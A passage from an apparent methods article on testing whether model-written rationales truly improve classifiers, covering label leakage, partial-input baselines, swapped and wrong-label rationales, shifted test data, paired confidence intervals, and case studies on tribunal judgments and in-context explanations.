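The evidence is weaker for ordinary datasets, where cues have many exceptions. Kavumba and colleagues found encouraging gains on counterfactual NLI, but did not run a usable control for the content of the explanations on that task. In a separate e-SNLI experiment, they replaced the explanations with unrelated text, and accuracy mostly fell far below chance, to 0% with random words. The models had probably stopped producing valid labels, so the result doesn't show how much a relevant explanation adds.

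The studies of highlights do not refute the findings on written explanations. A model can adjust one layer's attention and still classify much as before, but to write a sensible explanation it has to process at least some of the text's meaning. Its label may still not depend on that processing, especially when it gives the label first.

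## How to test a reported gain

A claim that rationales improve a classifier is usually based on a single comparison of accuracy with and without them. Seven further steps can narrow down where the gain came from. The first two take little effort and are sometimes enough to identify the source.

In an invented example, a classifier assigns one of two labels to each of 1,000 test texts. It scores 72% from the text alone and 90% when each text comes with a rationale written by a language model that had the gold label in its prompt. The reported gain is 18 points.

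### 1. Record what the explainer saw

The record should list everything that could have revealed the gold label to the explainer: the full prompt, any worked examples, the documents it read and the date its training data ended. It should also state how the researchers chose which rationales to keep, because discarding those that reach a wrong answer uses the gold label even if the prompt never contained it.

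The record should also include the wording of the explainer's prompt. *JPO* (2026) describes training models to predict criminal judgments with rationales from an explainer that saw both the case and the gold judgment. At first, the explainer reasoned backward from the label. With a prompt that made it reason forward from the facts, the trained model predicted the defendant's sentence better. The explainer had the gold judgment both times, so labeling both setups "label-guided" would hide the difference.

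If the explainer had no access to the label and the test items are newer than its training data, the gold label can't have leaked, although the explanation can still reveal the explainer's own guess. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* meets the second condition by using live-stream clicks from May 2025, two months after its language model's training data ended.

### 2. Run the classifier on each part alone

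The input-only classifier needs as much training data and tuning as the one given rationales. Otherwise, part of the gain will be due to a weak baseline. If the rationale-only classifier scores near chance, the gain is unlikely to come from simply copying the label from the rationale.

A high rationale-only score does not prove copying. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, showed this with ordinary NLI data. RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% from the whole pair. The researchers then took 300 pairs whose hypotheses likely contained cues and rewrote the premises so that a different label became correct. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. For five of the six possible label changes, the full model gave the new correct answer 76% to 90% of the time.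 When a neutral pair became an entailment, it did so only 42% of the time, so the cues still had some influence.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a classifier trained on one part of the input is a different model from one trained on both parts. Its score shows how well that part predicts the label in the dataset, not whether the full model relies on it. They also warn against deleting part of the full model's input at test time, because the unfamiliar format alone can change the prediction.

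A low score can mislead as well. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some trivial patterns appear only when a model sees both parts of the input. In SNLI, a hypothesis about a boy crying is more likely to be a contradiction if the premise ends with the word "camera", apparently because children in such captions are smiling at the camera. A model that reads only the hypothesis can't find this pattern, though adding that one word of the premise is enough to reveal it. Rationales may contain similar patterns that depend on a word in the input.

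Some overlap between rationale and input is legitimate. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026), the rationales are sentences copied word for word from the report to be classified. A rationale-only classifier therefore reads part of the input, and a high score could just mean that the sentences were well chosen. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how models revise a character's beliefs after new sensory evidence, has a related problem. A simple classifier that read only the wording of the evidence reached 67.8% balanced accuracy, against 60.7% for its baseline. The paper notes that this result can't distinguish accidental patterns from the intended difference between strong and weak evidence.

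### 3. Regenerate the rationales without the label

The next step is to delete the label from the explainer's prompt, change nothing else, and regenerate all the rationales. The classifier then has to be retrained on the new ones. Otherwise it will rely on them as much as it relied on the label-guided ones, which is why the T5 classifier of Wiegreffe and colleagues scored below its input-only baseline.

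In the invented example, accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. The remaining nine points of the gain can't come from the gold label. The nine lost points depended on giving the explainer the label, but they may not all be leakage, because the label also helps an explainer write well. When Shi and colleagues had two annotators score rationales from several prompts, adding the correct label improved the rationales considerably.

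One way to check for this is to compare the classifier's performance with both kinds of rationale on only the texts where the label-free explainer reached the right answer. If the classifier does equally well with both, the loss comes from the texts that the explainer got wrong, and seeing the label probably didn't make the rationales better written.

### 4. Replace each rationale with the explainer's bare guess

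A label-free rationale still reveals which label the explainer predicts. To measure how much of the gain comes from that prediction, researchers can replace each rationale with the predicted label alone and retrain the classifier. In the invented example, the classifier again scores 81%, so the predicted label is enough to match the result with the full rationale.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the general case for such controls in research on human choices. It lists weaker systems that a test must rule out before a model is credited with explaining a decision. One system predicts the choice and then uses a narrator to supply reasons for it. Another is told the outcome and then writes reasons for it. If these systems also pass the test, the test has not isolated explanation. The baseline that names the predicted class served the same purpose in the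 simulator experiments.

The control should use the explainer's guess from the rationale, not a label requested separately. A model that reasons first may guess better than one that answers at once, and comparing against the worse guess would make that improvement look like a benefit of the classifier using the reasoning. A bare label also leaves out the explainer's confidence. Hedging in a rationale is a sign that the guess may be wrong, so a fairer control would attach a probability to the label.

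Length differs as well, which is a reason to add a placebo. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, the task is to predict whether a viewer will click on a live stream, and the placebo is a randomly drawn, irrelevant text as long as the real explanation.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One pass, prediction only | 65.0% |
| Repeated training, placebo explanations | 71.1% |
| Repeated training, real explanations, fixed prompt | 75.1% |
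| Full method, which also revises the prompt after errors | 77.1% |

The six-point difference between the first two rows could come from the repeated training or the added text. Real explanations then added four points with a fixed prompt and six with the full method. But the placebo contained no guess about the specific viewer, so it can't replace the bare-guess control.

### 5. Swap rationales within and across classes

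One test replaces each text's rationale with one from another text with the same label, as Zhou and colleagues tried in *FLamE*. This changes the content but keeps the label cues. A second test uses a rationale from a text with a different label, which changes both. If accuracy holds after the first swap but collapses after the second, the classifier is relying on the label cues. If accuracy drops sharply after the first, the rationale's fit to the text matters. Fit may mean only that the rationale mentions the right people and objects, as it did after the extra training in *NILE*.

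A completely random swap mixes the two. With k equally common labels,

A_random = (1/k) · A_within + (1 − 1/k) · A_across

where each A is the accuracy after that kind of swap. The more labels there are, the more a random swap resembles a swap across classes. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) paired rationales at random with one of eight claims, and the part of the model that matches rationales to claims fell to between 9% and 17% accuracy, around the chance level of 12.5%. The paper infers that it reads the content of rationales and has not memorized surface templates. But if it had memorized one template per claim, A_within would be 100% and A_across zero, and the formula would also give 12.5%. The result rules out a model that ignores the rationale, not one that recognizes templates.

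For label-free rationales, the replacement should come from a text for which the explainer made the same guess. Choosing one with the same gold label instead would use that label and put back the information that step 3 removed.

A gain that survives retraining on swapped rationales may have nothing to do with labels. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B to rate how natural a conversation sounds and to explain the rating. The explanations were training targets and never part of the test input. Averaged over seven test sets, the squared error was 0.0179 without explanations and 0.0124 with them. Replacing the explanations with random words from explanations of the same score kept more than half of the improvement, with an error of 0.0150. Random words from all the explanations gave 0.0154, and random dictionary words gave 0.0168. Shah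 and colleagues suggest that the noise makes it harder to overfit. It is therefore useful to test random words alongside the within-class swap, and shuffled sentences when order might be the cue.

### 6. Supply rationales written for a wrong label

One test is to have the explainer write a rationale for an incorrect label, then give the trained classifier both the text and that rationale. A classifier that always follows the rationale would score close to zero, while one that checks it against the text should do much better. If accuracy stays near its usual level, the classifier can't have been copying the rationale's conclusion.

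Rationales for wrong labels also tend to be worse, and a classifier may reject them for that reason alone. Shi and colleagues found that their explainer wrote redundant and incoherent explanations when given incorrect labels. Blind raters could score both sets of rationales so that the comparison uses only pairs of similar quality. A classifier that follows a wrong rationale also isn't always copying the label, since a well-made argument with an invented fact could persuade a careful reader who couldn't check it.

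Researchers can also change the input, which doesn't require a bad argument. *JPO* tested models on 500 edited criminal cases and counted how often the predicted article of law, charge or sentence moved in the direction the law would require. The rate was 83% for the full method, 61% after ordinary fine-tuning and 43% for the untrained model. Those models wrote their own reasoning. To test a classifier that reads rationales, researchers could edit the text so that its label changes, keep the old rationale and see whether the prediction follows the text or the rationale.

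### 7. Test on shifted data

The last step is to test the classifier on data in which the suspected cue no longer correlates with the label. The data might contain rationales from a different explainer, or the same rationales with a telltale phrase removed. If the gain disappears, it probably depended on the cue.

A phrase's correlation with a label is not enough to choose the shift. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears, but this doesn't establish that a classifier uses the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used GPT-4o to edit such cues out of sentence pairs while preserving the relation between the sentences, and used a second model to check the edits. It then measured how the classifier's probability for the associated label changed on each pair. Of ten cues that correlated with labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment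 classification, the same procedure found no cue that the classifier used.

Shifted test data may be harder for every classifier, so researchers need to test the input-only classifier on it too. They can then compare the gain from explanations on the original and shifted data, not just the accuracy. Each shifted set tests only the cues it changes. A gain that survives the shift can still come from copying, because a classifier that copies the explainer's label will do well wherever the explainer is accurate.

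### Dividing the 18 points

The first four steps give these results for the invented example.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 72% | – |
| Text and label-guided rationale | 90% | 18 points |
| Text and label-free rationale | 81% | 9 points |
| Text and the explainer's bare guess | 81% | 9 points |

Nine of the 18 points depend on the gold label, so they would disappear in real use. The guess alone is enough to produce the other nine. No part of the gain has been shown to need the reasoning, though the reasoning could still be useful.

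The difference matters because two parts of a rationale can do the same work. Suppose a fifth classifier receives label-free rationales from which an editor has removed every statement of the conclusion, and it scores 79%. Then the guess alone adds nine points, the reasoning alone adds seven, and both together add nine. Adding the guess first gives it all nine points and leaves none for the reasoning. Adding the reasoning first gives it seven and leaves two for the guess. Neither order is the right one. Writing A for accuracy, g for the guess and r for the reasoning, the overlap is

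A(g, r) − A(g) − A(r) + A(neither) = 81 − 81 − 79 + 72 = −7

If this quantity were zero, each part's share of the gain would be the same whichever part was added first. A negative value means that the parts substitute for each other, and a positive value means that they work better together. A report should give the results for both orders. Here, the reasoning adds between zero and seven points, depending on the order.

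Classifiers with equal accuracy can also make different errors. The classifier given the rationale and the one given the guess each label 810 texts correctly, but perhaps not the same 810. If each is right on 60 texts that the other gets wrong, the reasoning changes the outcome on 120 texts and helps on half of them.

### Uncertainty on paired differences

All these classifiers take the same test, so the uncertainty depends on the items where two of them disagree. Let n be the number of test items, b the number that only the second classifier gets right and c the number that only the first gets right. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

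d = (b − c) / n

SE = (1/n) · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

and d ± 1.96 · SE is an approximate 95% interval. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 texts are right only with label-guided rationales and 30 only with label-free ones. The difference is then 9.0 points, give or take 2.3. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests would widen the margin to 3.1.

When the rationale is compared with the bare guess, b and c are both 60 and the interval is 0 ± 2.1 points. The reasoning might therefore raise or lower accuracy by about two points. With 200 test texts and the same proportions, the margin would be 4.8 points, and finding no difference would be very weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect.

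F1 scores need another method because they are not averages over items. The usual one is the bootstrap, which draws test items at random with replacement, keeping both classifiers' predictions for each item together, and recomputes the difference in F1. This is repeated several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the 95% confidence interval. If items come in groups, such as several claims from one court case, the bootstrap should draw whole groups instead of single items.

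These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Retraining with several random seeds shows how much the result depends on the training run. Because the seven steps produce many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* uses paired tests for accuracy, the bootstrap for F1, and a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

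### Outcome-revealing phrases in tribunal judgments

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, applied several of these ideas to the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They collected 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments and trained classifiers to predict whether the claimant won, lost or had some other result. The input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 tokens on average. A language model wrote the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome, but it worked from judgments written after the decision, so the summaries could still hint at the result.

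The main classifier used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases in this text. A language model flagged 200 of them, such as "respondents failed to", as likely to reveal the outcome. The researchers then tested the classifier on 1,128 claims that experts had labeled.

| Classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, flagged ones masked at test | 60.85 |
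| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |

The score of 56.07 shows that the flagged phrases are enough to achieve most of the performance. For comparison, always predicting a loss would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection, and employment-law doctoral students given the same summaries scored about 51. Like a rationale-only score, the 56.07 does not show how much the full classifier depends on those phrases.

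Masking the phrases at test time addresses that directly, and it lowers performance by only 1.4 points. The trained classifier uses the phrases but can usually reach the same answer without them. Because the drop is small, it needs a paired confidence interval, ideally one that keeps claims from the same judgment together. Retraining without the phrases lowers performance by 0.65 points, so a classifier can reach nearly the same performance from the rest of the text.

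These figures show why the shares of a gain attributed to different phrases need not add up to the total. One set of phrases produces most of the gain when used alone, but removing it makes hardly any difference because other phrases carry much of the same information.

Watson and colleagues conclude that the retrained model extracts genuine legal signals. That conclusion depends on the flagged list being nearly complete, which is doubtful. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate judged 30 of the phrases, they agreed with each other on 73%. The language model's judgments matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. Other leaks may well remain in the text. The list also seems to include phrases that don't leak the outcome. One that counts heavily toward a win, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a type of claim, and a lawyer would know the type of claim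 before any hearing.

### Swapped explanations in prompts

The second study swaps explanations between the worked examples in a prompt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four language models six worked examples, each with an explanation, followed by a new question without an explanation. The explainers saw the gold labels of the examples, but this can't leak the answer to the new question.

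For the swap, the researchers kept the six examples and their labels fixed and replaced each explanation with a random one from the same dataset, so any change in accuracy comes from the mismatch and not from a new choice of examples. Across six datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points when the models' own explanations were swapped, 6.4 for o3-mini's and 10.2 for GPT-4o mini's. The average loss was 5.2 points for human explanations, which were available for only two datasets. Individual results varied more. Swapping the models' own explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points on SNARKS, where the task is to spot the sarcastic sentence, and swapping human ones on ECQA made no real difference.

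The paper compares swapped explanations with matched ones, but comparing them with no explanation is just as informative. The table shows this second comparison, calculated from the paper's averages, for the best source of matched explanations on each of the five classification datasets.

| Dataset | Source | No explanations | Matched | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | Human | 79.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
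| e-SNLI | Human | 72.4% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| SNARKS | o3-mini | 58.7% | 81.6% | 75.5% |
| Boolean expressions | GPT-4o mini | 67.1% | 92.6% | 74.5% |
| Causal judgment | o3-mini | 61.9% | 63.4% | 56.0% |

On e-SNLI and causal judgment, a mismatched explanation was worse than none. On SNARKS, about three quarters of the gain remained after the swap, so most of it did not require explanations that fit their examples. The examples may simply have led the models to write out their reasoning before answering. An instruction to think step by step, with no examples, reached 75.2% on SNARKS, almost the same as the swapped explanations. These comparisons are rough, because the prompts without explanations used a different selection of examples and the datasets have only 168 to 310 items.

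Dhaini and colleagues also tried explanations from a different dataset, which lowered accuracy on all six datasets. On four of them, the loss was smaller than with swapped GPT-4o mini explanations from the same dataset. This may be because a swapped explanation from the same dataset can support the wrong label, while one from a different dataset is merely irrelevant. The study did not sort its swaps by label, so testing this would require separate results for swaps between examples with the same label and swaps between examples with different labels.
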